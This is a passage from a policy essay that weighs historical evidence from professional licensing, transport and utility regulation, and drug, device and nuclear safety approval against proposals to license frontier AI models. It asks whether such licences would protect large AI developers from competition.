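Their calculation also assumes that customers can value training correctly and that bad work hurts nobody but the customer. They say the second assumption may fail in construction, where a badly built wall can fall on a passer-by. The case for AI licensing rests mostly on harm to people who never bought the product, and their calculation leaves that harm out.

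### Whether customers got better service

Licensing could still be worth its cost if it improved the work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it did on a large online platform for home repairs. Customers posted more than a million requests there in 2015, according to the trade magazine JLC. Where licensing rules were stricter, competition was weaker and prices were higher, but customers did not give better ratings or return to the platform more often. When choosing whom to hire, they also responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence.

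The result is persuasive for the things a customer can see. A homeowner knows whether the electrician turned up and whether the lights work, but not whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years. The safety improvements that licensing aims at are often of this hidden kind and would not show up in ratings.

Deaths are a better measure, and Anderson and colleagues used them to study early laws on midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Most women then gave birth at home with one doctor or one midwife, so the link between the practitioner and the outcome was unusually direct. The researchers compared the change in deaths in childbirth after each law with the trend in states that had not changed their rules. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or around 50 per 100,000 births. One estimate for the years before the First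 World War is that midwives attended 40 percent of births. If that share is right and all the benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

General progress in hygiene could have produced the same pattern, so Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which cleaner habits should also have reduced. The midwife laws had no apparent effect on these deaths. The benefit was larger in states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, and in cities, where enforcement was probably stricter.

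Doctors campaigned against midwives, who competed with them for patients. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, a common and deadly infection, although studies at the time found higher death rates among women attended by doctors than among those attended by a trained midwife. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Many midwives were black or foreign-born, and they lacked the political influence to resist. Several states barred midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, which left that work to doctors. The laws that resulted from this campaign still saved lives. This is consistent with Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, and few examples are as clear.

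The laws do not seem to have caused a shortage of professional midwives either. Census figures show no significant fall in their number after licensing, though the census mostly missed neighbours and relatives who helped at one or two births a year.

The two studies may differ partly because the midwife laws brought standards to a trade that had none. Most modern research concerns slightly tighter or looser rules for occupations that are already regulated. For example, Anderson and colleagues cite a study which found that US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although there was some evidence that basic dental care cost more in those states.

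### Did states license because customers could not judge quality?

Law and Kim think economists have been too quick to explain early licensing as capture. Studies usually find that practitioners supported licensing, fewer people entered the profession afterwards and earnings rose. But the same results would appear if customers could not tell good practitioners from bad ones and licensing solved that problem. Honest practitioners would want the law because quacks were undercutting them, and pay would rise because the service had improved.

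Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930 to distinguish between the explanations. People in small towns knew which doctors were careless, but people in growing cities had to hire strangers. If licensing was a response to this problem, more urban states should have adopted it sooner, and across the eleven occupations taken together, they did. Licensing slowed entry in only four of the occupations: doctors, dentists, vets and architects. The first three sell directly to the public, and their mistakes can be disastrous. A bad haircut does little lasting harm, and licensing did not reduce the number of barbers.

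When Law and Kim looked more closely at medicine, they found that stricter licensing was associated with fewer deaths from appendicitis and childbirth and among infants, where a doctor's skill could make a difference. It did not raise doctors' incomes. Doctors hated malpractice suits, yet stricter licensing led to more of them, perhaps because clearer standards made bad care easier to prove.

The evidence from cities is weaker than it seems, because early licensing in urban states also fits Stigler's theory that practitioners organise more easily in large cities. When the eleven occupations were examined separately, only four showed a clear link between urbanisation and the timing of licensing, while eight were licensed sooner in states where they had more members per head of population. The results on deaths and lawsuits are harder to explain by self-interest alone, though Anderson and colleagues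 note that the figures on deaths in childbirth cover only two years, 1920 and 1930. Law and Kim conclude that licensing can raise quality, limit competition, or do some of both.

### Which of these conditions AI licensing would share

We can learn little about AI companies from the size of the wage effect, because their main costs are chips and electricity rather than years of school. The conditions that let licence holders gain are easier to compare between the professions and AI.

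The most important difference from AI is that in the licensed professions, many small competitors set the entry standard for newcomers. North Carolina's dental board let dentists act together and threaten prosecution, which cleared teeth-whitening kiosks out of the state's malls. No single dentist could have done this. Frontier AI has a few large developers, and the agency that Altman proposed in 2023 would have been a government body with no members elected by the companies. A few companies can organise more easily than thousands of dentists, but as direct rivals they may find it harder to agree on a standard.

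The danger from the dental case would return if developers' employees decided on license applications, or if the law left the standards to a body that developers fund. The Supreme Court's conditions suggest having an official with no stake in the industry review each refusal on its merits, with the power to overturn it. Alito's objection would then be stronger for AI than for dentistry, because a state can hire a retired dentist but would struggle to find independent experts on the newest AI models.

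Grandfathering should matter less for AI than it did for doctors. A doctor could use a grandfathered licence for the rest of a career, whereas an AI model loses most of its commercial value once better ones appear. If every new model needs approval, existing developers must soon meet the same standard as newcomers. Existing developers would benefit more from a licence that covered the company instead of a single model, especially if the law gave it automatically to firms that had already trained a large model.

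The dental board also stretched its authority to cover a service that the law did not mention. A compute threshold leaves less room for this than a phrase like "the practice of dentistry", because it is a number. But an agency that could lower the threshold, or add other tests for which models are dangerous, would have some of the board's freedom. The largest developers would then have a reason to ask the agency to use it against cheaper rivals.

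Professional licensing has no equivalent of the exemption for small AI developers. An electrician who works alone needs the same licence as one in a firm of a thousand, and the fall in employment that Kleiner and Soltas measured comes from people who never enter the trade. Licensing delays new workers by 1.1 years. Under a compute threshold, a similar delay would affect only the start-ups that tried to reach the top tier.

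State licences can also divide a national market. Blair and Chung cite an estimate that state-specific licences reduce workers' moves between states by 36 percent, while national licences do not reduce them. AI developers sell across the country, so a separate licence in each state would multiply their fixed costs.

On safety, AI today looks more like midwifery in 1900 than modern dentistry, because no licence exists and some of the possible harms are severe. But health officials made births safer by teaching midwives to wash their hands and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong. An AI licence would need requirements that prevent harm as reliably, and researchers still disagree about what those requirements are.

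## How entry and price regulation worked in railways, trucking, airlines, electricity and telephones

State licensing boards decided who could practise a profession but usually did not control prices. For much of the twentieth century, American regulators of transport, electricity and telephones controlled both entry and prices. Stigler's reasoning implies that an industry should gain more from this combination than from limits on entry alone. Not all regulated industries prospered, although critics of AI licensing often cite airlines and telephone companies. The same commission made trucking permits worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and oversaw railways that went bankrupt.

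### Railways

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to oversee the railways. The original act restricted how railways set prices but did not require a licence to build a line. One provision stopped a railway from charging isolated customers, mostly farmers, more than it charged for similar goods travelling between cities, where it often had competitors.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (2015, first published in 1965) that the railways encouraged federal regulation because they could not solve their problems alone. Historians had previously treated the act as a victory for farmers and other customers. The railways' main problem was price-cutting. They formed pools to share traffic or revenue, but members kept undercutting each other with secret rebates.

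Some of the evidence fits. As the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* recounts, the railway executive Albert Fink told the Senate in 1879 that he approved of a ban on rebates, and he asked for a federal commission to govern legal, enforceable pools. But the railways' main objection to the bill then before Congress was that it would outlaw pools, and the 1887 act did outlaw them.

A critique on the economics website Econlib objects that Kolko counted railways as supporters of regulation if they accepted any sort of commission, although a commission that only publicises complaints is very different from one that sets prices. Railways that crossed many states may also have wanted one consistent federal rule, even a stricter one. The free-market blog MasterResource quotes the historian Maury Klein, who concluded after three decades of debate that Kolko's version of capture had been "pretty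 thoroughly demolished".

Share prices are a better guide than speeches to who expected to gain from regulation. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast studied how the shares of railways and shipping firms moved as the act neared passage. They concluded that the public-interest and private-interest accounts each explain part of the act. Their later article, *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, adds that the ICC's early interpretations of the rule on isolated customers reversed some of the share-price effects.

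Congress later gave the railways more of what Fink had wanted. Moore writes in *Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* that new laws in the early twentieth century stifled price competition by banning discounts and secret price cuts, and that after the First World War the government's main concern was to make the railways profitable.

In the long run, regulation failed to keep the railways profitable. The economist Nancy Rose (1988) reports in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* that railway shareholders earned an average of only 2.2 percent a year from 1970 to 1975. By then the Interstate Commerce Commission was mainly capping prices and making it hard for railways to merge or close unprofitable lines. As customers switched to other forms of transport, the railways' share of freight between cities fell from 61 percent in 1940 to 35 percent in 1978.

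### Trucking permits and what they were worth

Almost anyone could start a trucking business in the 1920s. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes ICC studies from 1926 to 1932 that found thousands of small operators competing for business, many of them poorly trained and financially irresponsible. These truckers were taking freight on which the railways had charged high rates.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 put trucking under the ICC. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, in an Econlib article, attributes the act to persistent lobbying by state regulators, the ICC and especially the railways. The economist Milton Kafoglis, in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977), says that large trucking firms and large customers also lobbied for it. So truckers had to obtain licences partly because a rival industry wanted to limit competition from them, though those who obtained licences soon came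 to value them.

A new trucker needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" for particular goods on particular routes. Existing truckers got certificates by documenting their earlier service, but newcomers had to prove a public need, and existing truckers could contest their applications. The ICC seldom approved an application that threatened existing truckers' finances. It could refuse a newcomer even when nobody offered the proposed service, because an existing trucker said it would like to offer it.

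The ICC responded to critics by saying that it approved more than 80 percent of applications. Kafoglis thought this figure misleading. Most approvals were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, or were extensions that nobody opposed. Lawyers presumably discouraged clients from applying if they wanted to compete directly with existing carriers. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a licensing system is open.

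The ICC also controlled prices. Truckers had to file their rates 30 days in advance, and competitors could inspect and protest them. From 1948, an antitrust exemption let truckers set rates together. Some farm products were exempt from ICC control, and Moore reports that they cost 20 to 40 percent less to ship than the same products did when regulated. Cooked poultry, which the ICC regulated, cost nearly 50 percent more to ship than fresh poultry, which was exempt.

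Newcomers could rarely get a useful permit from the ICC, so they bought one from an existing trucker. The price is an unusually direct measure of what a licence is worth. Kafoglis gives the example of a trucker with $80,000 of equipment who would accept a 10 percent return but is allowed by regulation to earn 12 percent. The extra $1,600 a year is worth $16,000 today at a 10 percent discount rate, so a buyer should pay up to that much for the permit alone.

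Actual sums were often much larger. Associated Transport valued its permits at $976,000 in its accounts and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. According to the ICC, truckers bought 43 permits for a total of $776,800 and resold them, after about ten years on average, for $3.8 million.

The people who gained most got their permits free in 1935 or bought them cheaply. A trucker who later paid full price earned only an ordinary return, but had as much reason as anyone to defend the system, because opening the market would destroy the permit's value.

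Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, disputed that these prices proved monopoly profits. They argued that high returns might compensate truckers for high risk, although some of their evidence came from filings that truckers' rate-setting bureaus had made to justify price increases. They also pointed out that a permit could be worth a lot to one buyer because it completed a route and cut costs. And the 43 permits had all found buyers, whereas a substantial number of Associated Transport's permits attracted no bids.

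The ICC began relaxing its trucking rules in 1978, and Congress confirmed most of the changes in the Motor Carrier Act of 1980. Rose cites samples in which the average price of a permit fell from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982, so nearly all of a permit's value had come from regulation. Buyers may have paid part of that to escape pointless restrictions, since the ICC also freed truckers to choose better routes. The old rules had required one company to carry goods from Cleveland to Pittsburgh by way of Buffalo.

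Owners of trucking companies had also shared their gains with drivers. Union drivers in regulated trucking earned about 50 percent more than non-union drivers in the decade before deregulation, and 27 percent more afterwards.

Railways were partly deregulated in the same year, 1980, with almost opposite effects on the firms. Rose's figures mostly compare 1975 with 1985:

| | Trucking | Railways |
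|---|---|---|
| What the ICC mainly restricted | Entry and price cuts | Closures, mergers and price rises |
| Number of firms | Rose from 16,000 to more than 33,000 | Large railways fell from 73 to 26 |
| Prices after inflation | Fell nearly 20 percent | Fell 21 percent |
| Profits | Fell | Operating income rose about 160 percent |
| The industry's view of deregulation | Mostly against | In favour |

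(Changes in accounting and tax account for some of the rise in railway profits.)

### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled entry, routes, fares and mergers from 1938. The established airlines had supported the law behind it, and 16 of them received rights to the routes they already flew. According to FindLaw, six of these major carriers, known as trunk lines, had disappeared by 1978, and the government had let in no new ones. The CAB had turned down nearly a hundred petitions.

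The CAB regulated travel between states, so an airline that flew only within California or Texas could largely avoid it. Pacific Southwest Airlines did this in California and Southwest did it in Texas, and both charged much less than CAB-regulated airlines did over similar distances. Economists used these routes as a natural experiment to estimate what flying would cost without the CAB.

The experiment was imperfect because California's routes joined large cities with heavy traffic and good weather, which makes flying cheap under any rules. State agencies also had powers of their own, so the routes were not completely unregulated. In *The People of the State of California*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed a conflict between federal and state regulation of fares in both states. Still, new airlines had entered these markets and cut fares, which the CAB prevented elsewhere.

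High fares didn't bring the airlines correspondingly high profits. The CAB fixed fares but did not limit the number of flights on an airline's existing routes, so airlines competed by flying more often, and many seats went empty. A passenger could overpay by $20 for a ticket while the airline spent most of it flying a half-empty plane. Incumbents' profits can therefore understate what a licensing system costs the public.

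The economist Clifford Winston dates airline deregulation from 1974, when the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) began to encourage discount fares, to 1983, when the last controls on fares, entry and exit ended. Congress passed the main law, the Airline Deregulation Act, in 1978.

### Electricity

Early electric companies needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets. Many cities gave overlapping franchises to several companies and let them compete. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York set up powerful state commissions instead. Geddes explains in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992) that Wisconsin's commission fixed prices and required a new company to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Another 27 states had passed similar laws by 1914.

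In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland tested most economists' assumption that these commissions kept prices down. They compared states with and without a commission in the early 1920s, allowing for incomes, city populations and fuel costs, and found that prices differed by less than 5 percent. Economists took this to mean that regulation had done almost nothing.

The calculation was wrong because they had coded each regulated state as 10 where the formula called for 1, and had used the wrong kind of logarithm, according to Sam Peltzman's essay in Chicago Booth Review, *George Stigler’s Contribution to the Economic Analysis of Regulation* (1993). With both errors corrected, the data imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though the estimate is still statistically weak. The original result, which happened to favour scepticism about regulation,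 had already helped to start a line of research.

The economist Gregg Jarrell reached a different result in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) by comparing states before and after they created commissions. According to Geddes, utilities in the states that regulated early had charged 45 percent less than those in other states before regulation, and had made 30 percent less profit. After regulation, their prices rose by 25 percent and their profits by 40 percent. Jarrell concluded that companies in competitive states had wanted regulation to protect them from one another.

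Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, describe Jarrell's result as prices falling more slowly than elsewhere, so the 25 percent is probably a rise relative to other states. His finding also suggests a way to read the corrected version of Stigler and Friedland, because if states with low prices were the first to regulate, a later comparison would show lower prices in regulated states even if regulation had raised them.

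Higher prices do not prove capture, though. City officials sometimes demanded bribes from electric companies by threatening to let in competitors, and sometimes set prices too low to cover the cost of power stations. Investors might therefore have been unwilling to pay for new stations without a trustworthy state commission and somewhat higher prices. The economists Christopher Knittel and John Neufeld found patterns consistent with this explanation. Knittel, for instance, found that states short of generating capacity regulated sooner.

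Lyon and Wilson saw that the two accounts imply opposite effects on investment. Companies should have built more capacity if state regulation reassured investors, but less if it protected monopolies, because a monopolist raises its price and sells less. Using census data from 1902 to 1937, they found that companies built less under state regulation. They estimate that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more private capacity in 1937 without it. The figure is 195 percent for fast-growing California and only 2 percent for New Hampshire.

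These estimates depend on the method. The simplest version showed no statistically clear effect. Lyon and Wilson found one only after allowing for lasting differences between states or for faster growth in some of them. Less building could also mean that companies had stopped duplicating each other's power stations. But Lyon and Wilson found that output grew more slowly too, which an end to duplication would not explain, although earlier work by Neufeld and a colleague had pointed the other way. On balance the evidence favours Jarrell, but it is not strong enough to establish the size of the effect.

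When fuel and construction costs rose in the 1970s, consumer groups organised and commissions resisted price increases. According to Geddes, by 1981 utilities' return on equity was almost four percentage points below the cost of new debt. This fits Peltzman's model, in which regulators also seek consumers' votes, better than Stigler's. In most places, local monopolies survived until the 1990s. White (1996) reports that a 1992 federal law expanded competition among wholesale producers and let states decide whether to allow competition in sales to households and businesses.

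### Telephones

AT&T's protection began with an antitrust settlement. On 19 December 1913 its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general to avoid a federal lawsuit that might have broken up the company. AT&T promised, among other things, to connect independent local telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

*100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* (2013) praises the deal for making connection between networks a national goal. The deal also made competition harder. A document from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has regulated interstate telephone service since 1934, says that independents who connected to AT&T had to use its long-distance lines wherever they could. A competing long-distance company would have had to duplicate AT&T's entire network. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long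 Distance* adds that the deal set the terms on which AT&T bought out rivals for the next two decades.

AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation, which sold a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear, complained to the FCC about this restriction in December 1948 (History of Computer Communications). The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled it in 1956. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) calls the court's decision an important turning point for AT&T's monopoly.

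Two other small companies then challenged the telephone monopoly. Carter Electronics sold the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network, and in 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could use it. Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) asked for a licence to carry calls by radio between St. Louis and Chicago, and the FCC granted it in 1969. According to Technics History's *The Unraveling, Part 2* (2019), the FCC chose to treat each case as opening the market to a whole class of competitors, although the legal framework had not changed since Hush-A-Phone. Earlier commissioners had used the same statute to support a monopoly.

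When the Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, the company argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the same issues were before the FCC, according to History of Computer Communications. AT&T eventually settled, and in 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies. North Carolina's dental board later made a similar argument, that its position as a regulator put it beyond antitrust law.

### Why deregulation came anyway

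Trucking firms and airlines failed to save their regulation when major reforms favouring competition passed between 1975 and 1980. *The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) examines why. Political scientists had expected agencies, industries and members of Congress to protect the system together. The theory that industries acquire and keep regulation because they are organised also implies that trucking firms and airlines should have been able to save theirs.

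Trucking deregulation faced strong opposition from the kind of organized interests at the center of Stigler's theory. The main carriers' association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought it in hearings, in court and in Congress, and lost. Rose notes that the industry was not completely united, because companies that hauled only their own goods or hauled under contract wanted fewer restrictions. Small truckers, consumer groups and large customers such as Sears supported deregulation. In Moore's view, the ICC mattered most. Presidents Ford and Carter had appointed commissioners who intended to open the industry with or without a new law.

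According to *What caused airline deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk prefer to explain deregulation by a "politics of ideas". Economists had agreed for years that these controls were wasteful, and politicians found the argument useful when inflation and distrust of government made it popular. A Hoover Institution essay lists more specific circumstances in the airline case, most of them very hard to predict, including dissent inside the bureaucracy, a split among the defenders of regulation, and Senator Edward Kennedy's decision to hire the lawyer Stephen Breyer.

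A defender of the economic theory might answer that firms stop supporting regulation once it is no longer profitable for them. That explanation fits railways, which asked for deregulation, and may partly fit airlines, which had spent much of their gain from regulation on empty seats. It doesn't fit trucking, where buyers were still paying millions for permits in 1976. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* similarly finds that self-interest explains the deregulation of railways and air cargo but not of trucking and passenger airlines.

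So capture can be reversed even when the industry has a great deal to lose. But in trucking this took more than forty years, and customers paid higher prices in the meantime.

### The need test and the safety standard

The Interstate Commerce Commission could refuse a trucker with excellent drivers and well-maintained trucks because existing truckers already served the route. Under this kind of rule, called a need test, the applicant has to show that the public needs another supplier, and harm to competitors counts against the application. Offering lower prices weakens an application because it would take customers from existing firms. Under a safety standard, anyone who can do the work without hurting people may enter, however many others already have.

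American regulators often applied both, and supporters of need tests often cited safety. In 1935 they warned of worn-out trucks and exhausted drivers. But limiting the number of truckers is an indirect way to make trucking safer. Before 1983, only 100 federal inspectors enforced safety rules on hundreds of thousands of trucks.

Deregulation helps show which kind of rule produced the gains. The reforms of 1978 to 1980 weakened the need test and price controls in trucking but left safety rules in place, and Congress strengthened those rules in 1986. Permits still lost almost all their value, and the number of firms doubled. Neither should have happened if safety rules had been keeping newcomers out. The airline reforms likewise ended control of routes and fares, while the government continued to certify aircraft for safety.

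Safety did not obviously suffer in trucking either. Rose found that fatal accidents per mile continued to fall in the 1980s, though early evidence suggested that new firms had worse records than established ones. In California, trucks caused fewer accidents when the highway patrol inspected more of them. Rose concluded that governments worried about safety should enforce safety rules directly.

The change was neatest in telephones. AT&T had defended its ban on attaching other companies' equipment as protection for the network. In the 1970s the FCC replaced the ban with technical standards, and any manufacturer whose equipment met them could sell it.

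The AI licences proposed in 2023 would depend on safety tests, and none would require a developer to prove that the market needs another model. The licensing agency would not set prices either. The trucking and airline cases are therefore weaker evidence against these licences than critics suggest, since most of the gain from deregulating those industries came from removing the regulators' power to demand proof of need.

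An AI law could still introduce a need test in other ways. Some people fear a race between AI developers, and an agency that shared this fear might cap the number of licences. Existing holders would then have something like a 1970s trucking permit, whatever the reason for the cap. The law could also let existing developers contest a newcomer's application, as truckers could. An agency would want evidence from these developers because they know enough to spot real dangers, but it could accept their technical evidence and refuse to hear arguments that a new model would take their customers.

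## What safety approval did to firms in drugs, medical devices, nuclear power and aircraft

New drugs, high-risk medical devices, nuclear reactors and airliners need government safety approval before anyone may sell or operate them. Applicants do not have to prove that the market needs another supplier, which truckers once had to do, and the American agencies do not set prices. Unlike a dental board, which judges the person, these agencies mainly judge the product. A licence to release an AI model would work in much the same way, so these industries are probably a better guide to its effects than dentistry or trucking.

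Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost in such systems comes from the tests before the agency's decision. A drug trial costs roughly the same whether the company running it sells one product or fifty, and a fixed cost like this can favour large firms.

### The 1962 drug law

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked. The same law removed the deadline for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide and gave the agency control over clinical trials. (The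 FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.)

The best-known estimate of how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs comes from Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He counted drugs whose active chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

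Peltzman tested whether those drugs would have been useless. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, and in general they did not. By his deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's reviews, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. The law seemed to have reduced waste, but by much less than the value of the good drugs it kept out. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

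McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study under the same title. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, policymakers received such evaluations very coldly. The study's forecast rests on 15 annual figures, and it counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. Steady sales are also weak evidence that a drug works, since many patients recover anyway. The estimate also leaves out any gain in safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate, longer study. In Peltzman's favour, American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

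The timing of the fall in new drugs may matter more for AI than its size. American law had required evidence of safety since 1938, and companies still introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the 1950s. The fall came after Congress demanded proof of effectiveness and let the FDA supervise trials. The AI licences under discussion would not require developers to prove that their models are useful, so Peltzman's figure probably overstates the effect these licences would have. Supervised testing could still be expensive, and his study cannot separate its effect from that of the effectiveness requirement.

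### Which drug companies gained

Peltzman's totals do not show how the loss fell on different firms. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) compared companies with different research budgets, using British productivity trends as a control. He found that FDA regulation devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies suffered only a moderate decline and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than the decline reduced them.

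This is the closest any of these industries comes to confirming the critics' claim about AI, and it matches the earlier example of two firms and a fixed cost. It is not evidence of capture, though, because the 1962 law grew out of Senate hearings hostile to drug companies. The British comparison is also imperfect because, as Peltzman noted, most new British drugs came from firms with substantial American sales. American rules must therefore have discouraged some British research too, which would make Thomas's method understate the damage.

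More recent evidence supports this. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the years after 2017, when the government reduced barriers to making generic drugs. More manufacturers entered and prices fell, which implies that the barriers had protected existing sellers. The study also finds that easier entry for generics discourages research into new drugs, but that the benefit to consumers outweighed this loss.

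The order in which companies apply also matters. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) examines how long the FDA took to review new drug applications. It describes a pattern in which the first products for a particular use are treated more favourably than later ones, even if the later ones are better. Capture could produce this pattern, but so could pressure from patients. People with an untreatable disease will campaign hard for the first drug that might help them. Once they have one, a second drug is less urgent, and an official who approves it takes much the same risk but receives less gratitude.

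A start-up can benefit from this if it reaches an untreated disease first. Established companies have a different advantage because the agency knows them. An official who has checked ten applications from a company has a better idea of how far to trust the eleventh. This can favour older firms even when the official is honest and has no contact with lobbyists.

### How small drug companies survive

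Small companies now originate more than half of new drugs, by most industry counts, so the approval process has not completely closed the market to them. This is partly because they do not have to pay for the whole process. A small company can patent a molecule, run the early trials, and then sell the drug, or itself, to a larger company that can afford the late trials. BioNTech, for example, had never brought a product to market when it designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, and Pfizer ran the main trial, with about 44,000 participants.

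The government also helps. In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review an application with clinical data, but it can waive this fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the fee and qualify for tax credits. The waiver is small compared with the cost of the trials, so partnerships probably matter more.

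These partnerships leave large companies in control of the last and most expensive stage, which is consistent with Thomas's result. Small firms can invent drugs, but few can compete with Pfizer in selling many drugs worldwide. An AI start-up might reach a similar arrangement with a large developer or cloud company. It would have less bargaining power than a biotechnology firm, whose patent stops a partner from copying its molecule, because much of what makes an AI model good is know-how that no patent covers.

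In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for decisions by a target date. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that many critics blame the industry's financial influence for letting unsafe drugs onto the market, while patient groups and investors blame the FDA for being slow. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the order of drug approvals, traced the problem to laws meant to balance safety against speed. He and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An agency that had to decide on an AI model within a fixed number of days would also be tempted to rush its decision.

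### Medical devices, where the first firm waits longest

Being first has the opposite effect for medical devices. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk device of its kind, such as a coronary stent, spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in review than the devices that followed it. She estimated that this costs the first company $6.7 million on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage*.

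Stern found that the delay had little to do with new technology taking longer to understand. Reviews became meaningfully shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. So the delay seems to come mostly from not knowing what counts as adequate evidence. The pioneer and the agency have to work this out, and followers can then use the answer without repeating the process.

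Private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 percent of follow-on medical devices but only 7 percent of truly new ones. An article from Queen's University's Smith School of Business puts the share of financially constrained firms 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern says only that the pattern is consistent with a heavier regulatory burden on small firms, because they may avoid pioneering for other reasons, such as the cost of research.

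Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Firms produced more and better new technology, with the largest increases among smaller firms and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably rise. But the FDA had chosen device types that it already understood, so the result supports relaxing a rule after years of experience and provides little evidence about products whose dangers nobody has measured.

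Frontier AI looks more like devices than drugs in this respect, because nobody has settled on the tests a model should pass. The developer with the most capable model would be the first to need approval for each new ability, and would bear much of the cost of creating the standard. Approval might be quicker and cheaper for a smaller developer following a year later, unless the standard were built around the first developer's methods.

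### Nuclear power, where nearly everyone lost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has charged applicants roughly $300 an hour in recent years because Congress requires it to recover most of its budget from the industry. Preparing an application costs far more than the fees. The GAO reported in 2015 that designing a reactor and getting it certified or licensed could cost up to $1 billion to $2 billion.

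NuScale, a company founded in 2007 to build small reactors, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages at the end of 2016. It said preparing the application had taken more than two million hours of work and cost over $500 million. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. The NRC granted it in 2025. Before then, NuScale's first planned project, for a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, had collapsed as costs rose.

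Westinghouse, which had been building reactors since the 1950s, did little better. The NRC certified its AP1000 design in 2006 but did not approve an amended version until the end of 2011, partly because a new rule required reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Two AP1000s in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Regulation was only part of the trouble. Construction also started before the detailed design was finished, and few American suppliers or builders had recent nuclear experience.

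The high barrier to entry did not protect the owners of existing reactors from gas plants, which could supply the same electricity without an NRC licence. In the 2010s several owners closed working reactors because cheap gas had made them unprofitable. Owners also had to pay for safety changes, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they now pay the NRC about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. This outcome fits Salop and Scheffman's model, and a very expensive AI licence might hurt all American developers in the same way if businesses could use a nearly equivalent foreign or downloadable model.

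Congress has since tried to reduce the burden on newcomers. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, companies applying to license advanced reactors pay a little under half the normal hourly rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a type certificate, which shows that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. This practice is old, and its obvious advantage is that the people who know most about a Boeing aircraft work at Boeing.

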